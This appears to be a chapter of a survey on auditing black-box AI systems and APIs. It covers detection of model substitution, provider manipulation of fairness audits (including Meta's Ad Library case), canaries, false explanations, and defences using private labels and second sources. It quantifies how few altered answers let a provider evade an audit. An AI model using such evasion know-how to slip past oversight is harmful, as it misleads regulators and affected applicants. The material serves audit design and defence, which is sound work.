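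Subtler substitutions are much harder to catch. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save money. Classifiers trained to distinguish the text of quantised models from that of the originals were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. One original model scored 78.2% on a standard knowledge test, and its quantised version scored 77.8%. Asking a model for its name does not help either, because a quantised model gives the same name as the original, and a provider can instruct any model to give a false one.

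A provider can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calls this dilution. When Cai and colleagues tested a mix of 20% quantised-model answers and 80% original-model answers, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance.

#### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers of the same model can use different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and system prompts (standing instructions added to every request). *AgentProv* (2026) reports that system prompts alone can cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers for substituting another model. It proposes instead to compare how models choose and use software tools.

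*API-TAIL* (2026) keeps to text but tries to separate the provider's settings from the model. The auditor runs a local copy of the named model and measures how surprising each answer from the service is to it:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise)/standard deviation.

A different temperature or system prompt tends to shift all the answers together, so the auditor first finds the single temperature that brings the average z closest to zero. If a second model wrote some of the answers, a few will usually still stand out. The auditor counts those with z above 3 and compares that count with the counts the local copy produces under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

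On 26 endpoints presumed honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test's power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases. But in one case, where the substitute was an older version of the same model running on its developer's own platform, the power was zero, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. The power was 69% when the same older version ran on another company's platform, so the test may detect a substitute on one platform and miss it on another.

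Adapted versions of two other tests, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test, had no power against 10% dilution when they had to tolerate the same honest variation. As *DiFR* (2025) summarises it, the rank-based test compares one answer from the service with about 100 from a local copy, and if the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank. This test and *API-TAIL* both require a local copy of the genuine model, so, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) acknowledges, an auditor can't use them on models whose weights are secret.

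### What an alarm means for the audited predicate

A change test checks whether the model has changed, while a predicate audit checks whether it satisfies a rule. Suppose the lender's approval gap was 3 percentage points at the last audit and the limit is 5. The lender then trains its model for one more step, after which all five border inputs return a single answer and the gap moves to 3.1 points. The change test correctly raises an alarm, but the lender still complies with the rule. In Gao and colleagues' data, differences between providers' answers were only moderately correlated with differences in their accuracy on programming tasks.

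New hardware or software can trigger an alarm too. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the same two models, always taking the most likely token. The services' outputs never matched the local ones exactly. Whether an alarm is false depends on what the auditor is checking. An alarm caused by a new system prompt is false in a substitution audit, because the model is the same, but correct for the lender's auditor, because the system prompt is part of the target algorithm and may affect who gets a loan.

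The predicate may be false even if the change test detects no change. The audit may have missed a violation that already existed. The lender might add a rule, applied after the model runs, that refuses everyone under 21, and no one-token prompt would reveal it. The gap could also change because the applicants did, since it depends on both them and the model. A provider that recognises the test prompts could keep answering them with the old model while using a new one for all other prompts. This problem needs separate defences.

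### Using a cheap test to schedule the full audit

For these reasons, a change test works best as a trigger for further auditing. If the auditor can query the lender's language model directly and set its temperature to zero, the schedule could be:

1. During the full audit, find five border inputs and record 50 answers to each.
2. Every day, send each border input three times. Raise an alarm if at least four of them give three identical answers.
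3. After an alarm, repeat the check the next day. Treat two alarms in a row as a change.
4. After a change, rerun the full audit and find new border inputs, since the old ones may no longer be tied.
5. Run the full audit twice a year even if there is no alarm.

If daily results are independent, an unchanged model produces two false alarms in a row about once in 11 years. The daily checks take 5,475 one-token calls a year, and the two scheduled audits take 8,000 full calls. Log-probability tracking found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so the auditor might expect about one extra audit, or 4,000 more calls. The total is about 17,500 calls, compared with 48,000 for monthly reruns. The auditor would learn within about two days of a change that breaks the ties.

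An auditor who can only submit application forms cannot control the temperature. Applications that received mixed answers in the original audit can serve as rough border inputs, but at the lender's normal temperature a small change in the model shifts their approval rates only slightly. Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% with 80% power, for example, takes about 200 new calls even if the auditor knows the old rate exactly. Because each check needs so many calls, weekly checks are more realistic than daily ones.

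In either case, the report should give two dates, such as "the gap was 3 points on 1 March, and daily checks detected no change in the model up to 20 June".

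## Why a provider's answers to an auditor may not be trustworthy

Most of the methods so far assume that the auditor and ordinary users get their answers from the same system, but a provider that knows about an audit can answer the auditor from a different one. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) defines audit manipulation as a platform deliberately altering its answers to a regulator in order to pass, without changing its answers to other users. In the paper's example, a social media platform uses a more lenient moderation model during a fairness audit and returns to a stricter, biased one afterwards. The paper adds that regulators currently have to announce audits in advance, which gives the provider time to prepare.

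Providers have a motive to manipulate audits when the auditor's measure conflicts with their own. Le Merrer, in *Antagonistic audits of AIs*, cites YouTube's recommender, built to maximise watch time, and Facebook's advertising system, built to predict clicks. Changing them to satisfy an auditor's test of fairness or diversity might reduce watch time or make click predictions less accurate. In 1983 the president of American Airlines, whose SABRE system disadvantaged competitors, asked Congress why anyone would run an expensive algorithm without being able to bias it in their own favour. US regulators banned this kind of screen bias the next year.

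### Four gaps between the audit and the real system

An auditor can be misled in four ways, even if much of what the provider supplies is genuine. For the lender, they look like this:

| Gap | What is genuine | What misleads the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Selected data | Each past decision that the lender hands over | The chosen records don't represent all applicants |
| Altered answers | The decisions that ordinary applicants receive | The auditor receives different decisions on the same forms |
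| False explanations | The decision | The stated reason isn't the one that produced it |
| Later changes | Every answer, at the time of the audit | The lender has since changed its model |

Selecting which records to share mainly threatens audits that rely on the provider's own data, such as the historical data that New York City's rules on hiring tools call for. Le Merrer cites research showing that a provider can choose records that look fair, and that the auditor can't tell them from a representative sample. Altered answers threaten black-box audits directly, because those answers are the auditor's only evidence.

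An audit can become misleading even if the provider answered honestly, because the provider can change its model afterwards. Godinot assumes the provider may make any change that keeps its answers to the auditor's queries the same. If a lender's application form allows a million combinations of answers and the auditor recorded decisions for 800 of them, the lender could change its decision on any of the other 999,200 without contradicting the record.

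Any of these gaps can arise without bad intent. A faulty database export can leave out some users, an audit interface can run an outdated model, an explanation can oversimplify, and providers regularly update their models. Three cases involving Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show how much the evidence of intent can vary.

### Meta's Ad Library and Japanese regulators

Meta's Ad Library is a database in which anyone can search for advertisements on the company's platforms. In December 2025 Reuters, in an investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), reported from internal Meta documents about scam advertisements that in 2024 the company feared Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta employees had realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams.

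Employees identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted advertisements that appeared fraudulent. They wrote that they wanted to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". They found fewer than 100 such advertisements in the last week of the effort, and none in the last four days.

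Meta deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, so the search results were accurate. But they became a poor guide to the advertisements that the searches did not cover. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements, 300 of which appear under the most popular search terms. Deleting those 300 would remove only 3% of the scams, but the regulator's searches would then find none.

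Meta also made its systems recheck every advertisement that appeared in a new search. An auditor who repeated a search might therefore find fewer scams the second time, even if the rest of the platform hadn't improved. According to Interaksyon's copy of the story, *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), employees later compiled keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

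Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that removing scam advertisements from the library was misleading. He said that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. The deletions did reduce the number of scams, but searches of the library could measure the reduction only if they covered a representative sample.

This case has the clearest evidence of intent, because employees wrote down that they wanted to influence what regulators would find. The evidence comes from documents that Reuters reviewed, not from a court ruling. Some later accounts go slightly beyond that evidence. For example, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) write in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that Meta monitored the terms used by Japanese regulators, whereas Reuters reported that Meta used the terms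 most popular among Japanese users of the library.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had broken EU law in how it handled scam advertisements, which Meta "firmly" rejected (ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026)). The finding concerns Meta's risk assessment, detection of fake accounts and tools for reporting scams, so it doesn't settle the dispute over the library.

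### The faulty data for Social Science One

Through a project called Social Science One, Facebook shared data with academics, including how often users viewed, clicked on and shared particular web links. In September 2021, The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* reported that the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users. Facebook had left out everyone without detectable political leanings. Gary King, who co-chaired the project, said dozens of papers had relied on the data since February 2020, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

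Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error, Wyrich reported in the Daily Dot. The available evidence supports this explanation. Allen and colleagues accepted Facebook's invitation to check how the error affected their work, and reported the results in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. Fake news accounted for 10% of clicks in the faulty data but 7% in the corrected data, so the error had made Facebook look worse, though their main results hardly changed.

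Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention this case as an example of a platform behaving differently during an audit. It is better described as a plain error in selected data, but for a researcher with no other source, the effect was the same as if Facebook had left out the users on purpose.

### The Facebook election study

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a team that included outside academics and Meta employees showed randomly chosen Facebook users a feed in reverse chronological order and compared it with Facebook's usual algorithmic feed. The team reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed.

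But Meta changed the algorithmic feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, intended to make untrustworthy news less visible after the US presidential election. The original paper didn't report them. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% in this period.

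The algorithmic feed had 59.1% of the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content, a difference of 40.9%. If the changes lowered that 59.1% figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would otherwise have been 59.1%/0.76 ≈ 78%, a difference of 22%. If they took effect only on election day, 3 November, the difference without them would have been about 32%. Both estimates are rough, partly because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. Even so, the study's result describes a feed under emergency measures and may not apply to the feed at other times.

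Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions and had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The editor of *Science* decided that the paper needed no correction but published an editorial about the concerns. The critics warn that a company could change its feed to influence a study if it knew that researchers were watching. They don't allege that Meta did this, and in a statement from University College Dublin they "applaud" Meta's change to the feed. The researchers had registered their experiment in advance, which platforms don't do with changes to their algorithms.

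### How few altered answers can change a verdict

If a provider does alter answers, it may need to alter very few. Let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of queries from the two groups, and let n_min be the smaller of the two. Changing one decision in group 1 changes that group's approval rate by 1/n₁, and changing one in group 0 changes that group's rate by 1/n₀. A single alteration can therefore reduce the demographic parity gap by at most 1/n_min. Godinot and colleagues conclude that a provider whose true gap exceeds the limit must alter at least

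m = (|gap| − limit) × n_min

answers to pass, rounded up to a whole number.

With 400 queries split evenly between two groups, n_min is 200 and each altered answer reduces the gap by 0.005. A provider with a gap of 0.06 and a limit of 0.05 has to hide 0.01, which takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 altered answers. If the smaller group had 40 queries, one altered answer would be enough.

Targeted alterations distort the gap far more than random errors, which barely change it at a rate of 1%. If the provider chose which 1% of answers to alter (four out of 400), it would shrink a 12-point gap to 10 points.

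The auditor can't detect a 1-point change from the measured gap alone, because with 200 queries per group and approval rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points. Those two alterations would matter only if the auditor based the verdict on which side of the limit the measured gap fell. An auditor who reports a violation only when the whole confidence interval lies above the limit would find gaps of 6 points and 5 points equally inconclusive.

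### Catching altered answers with canaries

A canary is an audit query whose true answer the auditor already knows from another source. For example, the auditor might submit some of the forms through an ordinary customer account before the audit. If the provider answers one of them differently during the audit, the auditor has evidence of an alteration.

Suppose the provider alters m of the n answers, and the auditor has included k canaries. Godinot and colleagues calculate the chance of catching the provider as follows:

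1. A canary works only if the provider can't distinguish it from the other queries. Let q be the probability of this.
2. The provider then alters the canary's answer with probability m/n, so each canary exposes the manipulation with probability qm/n.
3. Each canary fails to expose it with probability 1 − qm/n, and all k fail with probability (1 − qm/n)ᵏ, if they are independent.
4. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

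1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

For the two alterations in the earlier example, with five canaries and q = 0.8, qm/n is 0.8 × 2/400 = 0.004. The chance of catching the provider is 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. Hiding a larger gap requires more alterations, which are easier to catch:

| Gap to hide | Altered answers out of 400 | Caught with 5 canaries | Caught with 50 canaries | Canaries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
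| 1 point | 2 | 2% | 18% | 748 |
| 3 points | 6 | 6% | 45% | 249 |
| 7 points | 14 | 13% | 76% | 106 |

The 748 canaries in the first row wouldn't fit into an audit of 400 queries. Enlarging the audit doesn't improve the odds of detection if the number of canaries stays the same. In an audit of 4,000 queries, the provider would have to alter 20 answers to hide 1 point, but this is still 0.5% of the total, so five canaries would again detect the changes only 2% of the time.

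Manipulation is even harder to detect when the groups differ in size. In one of Godinot and colleagues' experiments, the audit set contained 18,225 online posts, of which only 1,519 came from the smaller language group. Their formula implies that a provider could hide half of the 0.8-point gap by altering about seven answers. With q = 0.8, 50 canaries would have only about a 1.5% chance of detecting those changes. Auditors therefore need stronger defences, such as using private knowledge of the correct answers or hiding which queries belong to the audit.

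### The bouncer problem

A provider can also report its decision truthfully but give a false reason for it. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them they are wearing the wrong shoes. A person who was wearing those shoes cannot disprove the explanation.

Suppose the lender refuses a 24-year-old applicant because of age, but says, "We refuse anyone who earns under €2,500." The applicant earns €2,400, so the explanation fits the refusal. But it also applies to everyone else who earns under €2,500, and the applicant can't check the decisions about them. For any single decision, some rule that ignores age gives the same result, so one decision and one explanation can't show that the lender ignores age.

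A second applicant can expose the false explanation:

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 24 | 44 |
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €2,400 |
| Debts | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Decision | Refused | Approved |
| Explanation | "We refuse anyone who earns under €2,500" | "We approve anyone who owes under €5,000" |

Both applicants earn under €2,500 and owe under €5,000, so the two rules require opposite decisions for each of them. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, but the pair is incoherent, so at least one must be false.

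If the lender uses age but always gives other reasons, its explanations to some pair of possible applicants must contradict each other. Because the lender uses age, there are two possible applicants who differ only in age and get different decisions. Each explanation mentions only facts that the two applicants share, so both explanations apply to both applicants but support different decisions.

Finding the pair is harder. If changing the age changes the decision for 2% of applicants, an auditor who already suspects age needs 149 pairs of applicants who differ only in age for a 95% chance of finding one with different decisions. An auditor who doesn't know which input the lender is hiding has to search far more combinations. Ordinary applicants who compare their letters will rarely find anyone who matches them on every other field. Le Merrer and Trédan tested a neural network on German credit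 data and found that an observer was unlikely to spot the deception in practical settings. They suggest that users could pool their observations, or that providers could be required to prove their explanations cryptographically.

An incoherent pair shows that an explanation does not hold as a general rule, but the lender may not have meant to deceive. It might have refused the first applicant because of low income combined with a short employment history, and mentioned only the income to keep the letter simple. An outside auditor would find it hard to tell a careless summary from a deliberately misleading one. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study that found Facebook's explanations for why users see particular advertisements "incomplete" and potentially misleading.

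### When honest answers disagree

A canary can also give a different answer during the audit for innocent reasons, and the auditor should rule these out before alleging manipulation:

| Possible cause | How the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The audit interface runs a different version of the model | Record version identifiers where available, and ask the provider when it last updated each interface |
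| The provider changed the model between the two queries | Send the canary through both routes at the same time |
| The ordinary account's history affects the answer | Use new accounts with identical settings |
| The provider is testing a change on some users | Send the canary from several ordinary accounts |
| The model's answers are partly random | Send the canary several times through each route |

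Personalisation alone can cause large differences. On TikTok, most posts differed even between bots that behaved identically, so a feed can't serve as a canary the way a loan decision can. The source of a canary's known answer also matters. Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could have people label the canaries, but a provider's model can disagree with those labels simply because it makes mistakes.

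Even rare honest differences weaken the evidence. If an honest provider answers 1% of canaries differently, about 5% of audits that use five canaries will show at least one difference. That is more than the 2% chance of using five canaries to catch a provider who alters two answers out of 400. The auditor therefore has to measure the honest rate first, by comparing ordinary accounts with each other. If that rate is 1% and 4 of 50 canaries differ, chance is an unlikely explanation, because an honest provider would produce four or more differences only about 0.2% of the time.

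The direction of the differences is also informative. A provider that wants to hide a gap would change refusals to approvals in the disadvantaged group, or approvals to refusals in the other, whereas random variation would normally also produce some changes that widen the gap. But a provider that had just installed a fairer model for everyone would also produce changes mostly in one direction. To distinguish a model update from concealment, the auditor can resend the canaries from ordinary accounts during the audit and again some weeks later. If those accounts get the new answers both times, the provider has probably updated its model. If they still get the old answers while the auditor gets the new ones, the auditor has good reason to ask for an explanation.

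## Limiting false answers with model constraints, private data and second sources

Canaries rarely catch a provider that alters only a few answers, and a provider that passes them can still change its model after the audit. An auditor can help limit both kinds of manipulation by knowing what type of model the provider uses, what the correct answers to the queries are, or what answers ordinary users receive.

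### Declaring the type of model

Yan and Zhang's active auditing methods also address this problem. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate of the parity gap stays accurate even when the provider switches models afterwards. They assume that the provider has declared its hypothesis class H. The new model must also give the same answers to the audit queries as the old one, because the auditor could resend those queries.

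If h is the model during the audit and S is the audit set, the provider can switch to any model in

H(h, S) = all models h′ in H with h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S.

The auditor wants the gaps of these models to be close together. Their spread is the diameter:

diameter = largest gap in H(h, S) − smallest gap in H(h, S).

As in active auditing, the auditor can report the midpoint once the diameter is at most 2ε. The estimate then stays within ε of the true gap even after a switch.

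Consider a lender that declares that it approves everyone whose monthly income reaches a threshold. Applicants have one of six incomes, with this (invented) distribution:

| Monthly income | Share of group 1 | Share of group 0 | Gap if this is the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 5% | 10% | 0 points |
| €1,500 | 10% | 20% | 5 points |
| €2,000 | 15% | 25% | 15 points |
| €2,500 | 25% | 20% | 25 points |
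| €3,000 | 25% | 15% | 20 points |
| €3,500 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The lender refuses an applicant who earns €1,500 and approves one who earns €3,000. Given these answers, the threshold must be €2,000, €2,500 or €3,000, which makes the gap 15, 25 or 20 points respectively. The diameter is therefore 10 points, the difference between the largest and smallest possible gaps. If the auditor reports 20 points, the report will be wrong by at most 5 points even if the threshold changes to another that fits the two answers.

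A third query can narrow the range, but the result depends on the amount the auditor asks about. If the auditor asks about €2,500 and the lender approves, the threshold could be €2,000 or €2,500, and the gaps still differ by 10 points. If the auditor asks about €2,000 instead, the thresholds left in the worst case are €2,500 and €3,000, and the gaps differ by only 5 points.

Without the declaration, the lender could decide separately for each income, and the first two answers would leave it free to approve or refuse applicants at the other four incomes. The gap could then be as low as −5 points or as high as 25, a diameter of 30 instead of 10.

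Manipulation-proofness can also require far more queries than estimating the current gap. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, the model refuses everyone in group 0 and can make any decision on each of n equally common types of applicant in group 1. If n is a million, 24 random queries are enough to estimate the gap to within 25 points with 90% confidence. To guarantee the same accuracy after a switch, the auditor would have to query 500,000 types, because the lender can change its decision on every type the auditor doesn't query.

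### Models that can fit any set of answers

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that clever query selection doesn't help if the provider's model could be any function at all. Let s₁ and s₀ be the shares of group 1 and group 0 that the auditor has queried. The provider could approve everyone else in group 1 and refuse everyone else in group 0, or do the reverse. Switching from one extreme to the other moves the first group's approval rate by 1 − s₁ and the second's by 1 − s₀, so

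diameter = 2 − s₁ − s₀.

Parity gaps range from −1 to 1, so a diameter of 2 means the gap could be anywhere in that range. After an auditor has queried a tenth of each group, the diameter is still 1.8, or 180 percentage points.

The result depends only on the share of each group that the auditor has queried, so a random sample with the same shares does as well as any adaptive strategy. This assumes that no single application form is very common, since the auditor could otherwise gain by querying the most common forms first. Random sampling also does as well as any adaptive strategy when the auditor doesn't know the hypothesis class, because any function remains possible. Random queries still give a good estimate of the gap at the time of the audit, but they can't stop the provider from changing it later.

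Real models can't represent every function, which can limit how much a lender can change its decisions after an audit. Godinot and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that memorises the decisions for m applicants and refuses everyone else. Suppose there are 300 applicants in group 1 and 700 in group 0, and the auditor queries 10% of each group and receives only refusals. With m = 50, the lender could later approve 50 people, all from either group. The diameter, or the range of possible differences between the two groups' approval rates, is therefore 50/300 + 50/700 ≈ 0.24. With m = 1,000, the diameter is 1.8, the same as for a model that can represent any function.

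The paper also extends the theorem to large models that can fit any audit set of a limited size and still predict well elsewhere. But the bound is zero or negative when the auditor queries the same share of both groups, which is the most natural design, so it guarantees nothing in that case. The evidence for realistic models comes mainly from the experiments.

#### Capacity and the cost of evasion

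Godinot and colleagues tested linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They ran about 500 combinations of model type and settings on three datasets: exam results for 395 students, COMPAS data on 6,172 defendants and incomes for 22,268 people. They measured each class's capacity by how well its best model could match random labels, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect match). They then computed the average diameter after random audits of 10% of the data.

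The diameter grew with capacity on all three datasets. On the income and student data, it came close to 2 for the most flexible classes. On COMPAS, no class had a capacity above 0.2, and the effect was weaker. On the two larger datasets, the most accurate settings had fairly low capacity and a diameter near zero, so an honest provider would probably choose a model that is easy to audit.

Before declaring its model class, a dishonest provider could choose settings that leave more room for manipulation. Within each type of model, the researchers compared the most manipulable settings with the most accurate ones. The loss of accuracy was below 1% in every case except decision trees and linear models on the student data. This small loss matters little for linear models on the larger datasets, because even their most manipulable settings left little room for manipulation. Boosted trees are a greater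 concern because they combined high capacity with a negligible loss of accuracy.

A regulator could try to limit false answers by allowing only simple models for certain decisions. However, queries alone can't confirm that a provider uses the type of model it declared. An auditor can disprove the declaration, for instance by finding that a lender that says it uses an income threshold approves someone with an income of €2,000 and refuses an otherwise identical applicant with €2,500. If no contradiction appears, someone still has to inspect the model to confirm the declaration. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or some form of certificate from the provider.

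### Checking answers against private labels

The constraint on later changes assumes the provider answers the audit with its real model. If the provider may be altering its answers, the auditor can compare them with correct answers from an independent source. For example, a lender's auditor might have records of 200 past borrowers, including which of them repaid.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues analyse this approach in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. They start with the set of plausible models, meaning those the auditor could reasonably expect from an honest provider. With labelled data, these are the models whose error on the labels is below a threshold τ. Godinot sets out the resulting audit as a short procedure:

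1. Send every labelled case and record the decisions.
2. Calculate the error, which is the share of decisions that differ from the labels.
3. Calculate the parity gap.
4. Pass the provider if the error is below τ and the gap is within the limit. Otherwise, fail it.

The auditor should report the two results separately, since a large gap is evidence of unfairness and a large error is a sign of possible manipulation.

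Suppose the 200 borrowers include 100 from each group, the limit on the gap is 5 points and τ is 12%, so the provider can make at most 23 errors. In group 1, the lender's real model wrongly approves 8 people and wrongly refuses 3. In group 0, it wrongly approves 2 and wrongly refuses 7. The table compares its honest answers with two ways of altering 15 of them:

| Answers | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 0 | Gap | Errors |
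|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 60 | 50 | 10 points | 0 |
| Honest model | 65 | 45 | 20 points | 20 |
| Altered without knowing the labels | 65 | 60 | 5 points | About 31 |
| Altered with knowledge of the labels | 57 | 52 | 5 points | 5 |

In the third row, the lender approves 15 refused applicants from group 0 at random. Most of them would have defaulted, so the errors rise above the threshold and the audit exposes the manipulation. In the last row, the lender knows the labels and corrects only the 15 mistakes that help it most. Its answers pass both tests and look more accurate than those of its real model.

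#### Why public data gives no protection

The last row is an instance of a general theorem. Let F be the set of fair models and Hₐ the set of plausible ones. If the provider knows both sets, it can answer queries using any model in both and appear fair and honest. The audit only makes sense if such a model exists, because otherwise every plausible model would be unfair and the auditor could reach a verdict without any queries.

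The proof holds however many labels the auditor has and however strict the threshold is, so a public benchmark or a comparison with published models gives no protection if the provider knows which ones the auditor will use. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that a declared hypothesis class is also shared knowledge, which helps explain why it constrains providers so weakly.

#### How often private labels expose manipulation

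The same paper calculates a detection rate for a provider that doesn't know the labels. It represents the n answers as a point in n-dimensional space. The plausible answers fill a ball of radius τ around the correct labels, and the answers with no parity gap lie on a flat surface at distance δ from the labels. The provider moves its honest answers to the nearest point on that surface, and the auditor detects the change if the new point is outside the ball.

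The calculation also assumes that the honest answers are inside the ball and equally likely to be anywhere in it. The detection rate is then

1 − (I + (δ/τ)(1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2))/W,

where I is the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to arccos(δ/τ), and W is the same integral from 0 to π/2. The published formula has a minus sign where the geometry requires the plus, and can give probabilities above 1. The corrected version gives these rates:

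| δ/τ | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If both groups repay at the same rate, δ is zero and the auditor never detects the manipulation, because removing the gap in approval rates moves the answers closer to the correct labels. The method works best when repayment rates differ between the groups, because an accurate model then can't easily approve both at the same rate.

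The high rates in the table depend heavily on the assumption about honest answers. In 100 dimensions, half of a ball's volume lies within the outermost 0.7% of its radius. Under that assumption, most honest providers are therefore barely accurate enough to pass, so the audit would detect almost any alteration. A provider whose model is much more accurate than τ requires can alter its answers more without being detected.

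#### Results on photographs and census data

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested private labels on two datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling", and the researchers measured the gap between men and women for a small neural network. ACSEmployment contains US census records, and they used those from Minnesota in 2018. They trained boosted trees and logistic regression to predict who had a job, and measured the gap between people recorded as white alone and everyone else.

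The experiments simulated dishonest providers using four existing methods for making models fairer. Providers would normally apply these methods to the model that serves their users, but the simulated ones applied them only to the answers they gave the auditor. They could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points this way, often all of the unfairness in the unmodified model.

The researchers then set τ to the error of the most accurate model they had trained for each task, and varied the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries. For CelebA's smiling label, the unfairness a provider could hide shrank towards zero as queries increased. For the other CelebA label and both census models, the provider could still hide some unfairness after 5,000 queries. Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models have similar error rates and the auditor can set a tight threshold, but on harder tasks an unusual number of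 errors is less suspicious.

Setting τ to the best known error also creates a risk of false accusations. If the best model is wrong 12% of the time and an honest lender's model is wrong 14% of the time, the honest lender fails the audit. The auditor can raise τ to avoid this, but a dishonest provider can then use the extra permitted errors to hide a gap.

Good labels may be hard to get. A bank has no repayment records for applicants it refused. If the auditor guesses which of them would have repaid, an honest bank may disagree with many of the guesses.

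### Comparing the official interface with a second source

An auditor can avoid needing correct labels by checking what ordinary users receive. This check is especially important when the provider supplies a special interface for audits. If the provider runs a separate, consistently fair model behind that interface, the auditor cannot discover that users get something else, however many times they query it.

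*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a survey of audit tools, reports that investigators distrusted official interfaces because companies control them. It describes two sources that companies control less directly. Auditors can scrape the pages that users see, or ask users to donate their data, as Mozilla did in its YouTube Regrets project. Donors are seldom a random sample of users, so their data is a poor basis for estimating a parity gap. This matters less for a consistency check, because the auditor compares the two answers to the same input.

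Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, turn such comparisons into a statistical test. If the two sources should match perfectly, one mismatch is enough to reject the claim that they are the same. Usually they match less well, because they record different details or come from different times. Let p be the share of an honest provider's answers that match, and γ the share of answers that a dishonest provider alters. The expected share of mismatches is

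γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p).

The auditor raises an alarm when the number of mismatches would be unlikely for an honest provider, for which γ = 0.

#### Dividing the budget

Every query that the auditor uses for a comparison is one fewer for measuring the gap. Suppose the auditor can send the lender 1,000 applications in total. The auditor sends most of them through the official interface and uses the rest to resend some of the same applications through ordinary customer accounts. The lender alters 3% of its official answers, enough to hide 6 points of the gap between two equally large groups, and 1% of honest answers differ for innocent reasons. With approval rates near 50% and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the results are:

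| Comparisons | Different applications | Margin of error on the gap | Chance of detecting the alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 6.2 points | 0% |
| 100 | 900 | 6.5 points | 56% |
| 300 | 700 | 7.4 points | 95% |
| 500 | 500 | 8.8 points | Over 99% |

Le Merrer describes the same trade-off, in which a more accurate estimate of the gap makes inconsistencies harder to spot. In this example, the first 300 comparisons are worthwhile because they widen the margin by only 1.2 points. Platforms may limit or ban ordinary accounts, so the auditor has to save them for checking. An auditor who could easily send all 1,000 applications through such accounts would not need the official interface.

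The comparisons are less effective when the sources are hard to match. In one of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' examples, a recruitment tool's official interface has a field for gender, but its public website accepts only a résumé. The auditor guesses gender from the last letter of the first name, which is right for 94.2% of the French names the researchers used. If wrong guesses alone made 5.8% of comparisons fail, 300 comparisons would detect the lender's alterations only a little over half the time.

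The paper tests this method on a model that predicts income from census data. The model's approval rate for women was 24% of its rate for men, below the 80% minimum. The provider hid this by changing about 32% of the women's refusals to approvals. The paper reports a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation with 127 comparisons out of 750 queries. However, its formula gives nearly 100% for the values it states, so the 70% figure needs checking before anyone uses it to plan an audit.

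#### Keeping the second source independent

The provider must not supply the expected mismatch rate. If the lender claimed that 4% of decisions normally differ between its two interfaces, an auditor who believed it would raise an alarm only at 19 mismatches in 300 comparisons, instead of at 7. The chance of detecting the 3% alterations would fall from 95% to below 5%. As with canaries, auditors should measure the rate themselves, for example by testing a name-based guess on census data.

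The provider may also recognise the auditor's ordinary accounts and give them the same false answers. Auditors can make their accounts harder to recognise by using different network addresses and imitating real users. Le Merrer warns that they still have no proof that the platform treats their bots like other users, and compares the problem to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Data donated by users offers some protection because it comes from accounts they already use for their own purposes.

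A mismatch doesn't prove intent either. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite researchers who found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. The auditor has to rule out innocent causes before alleging manipulation.

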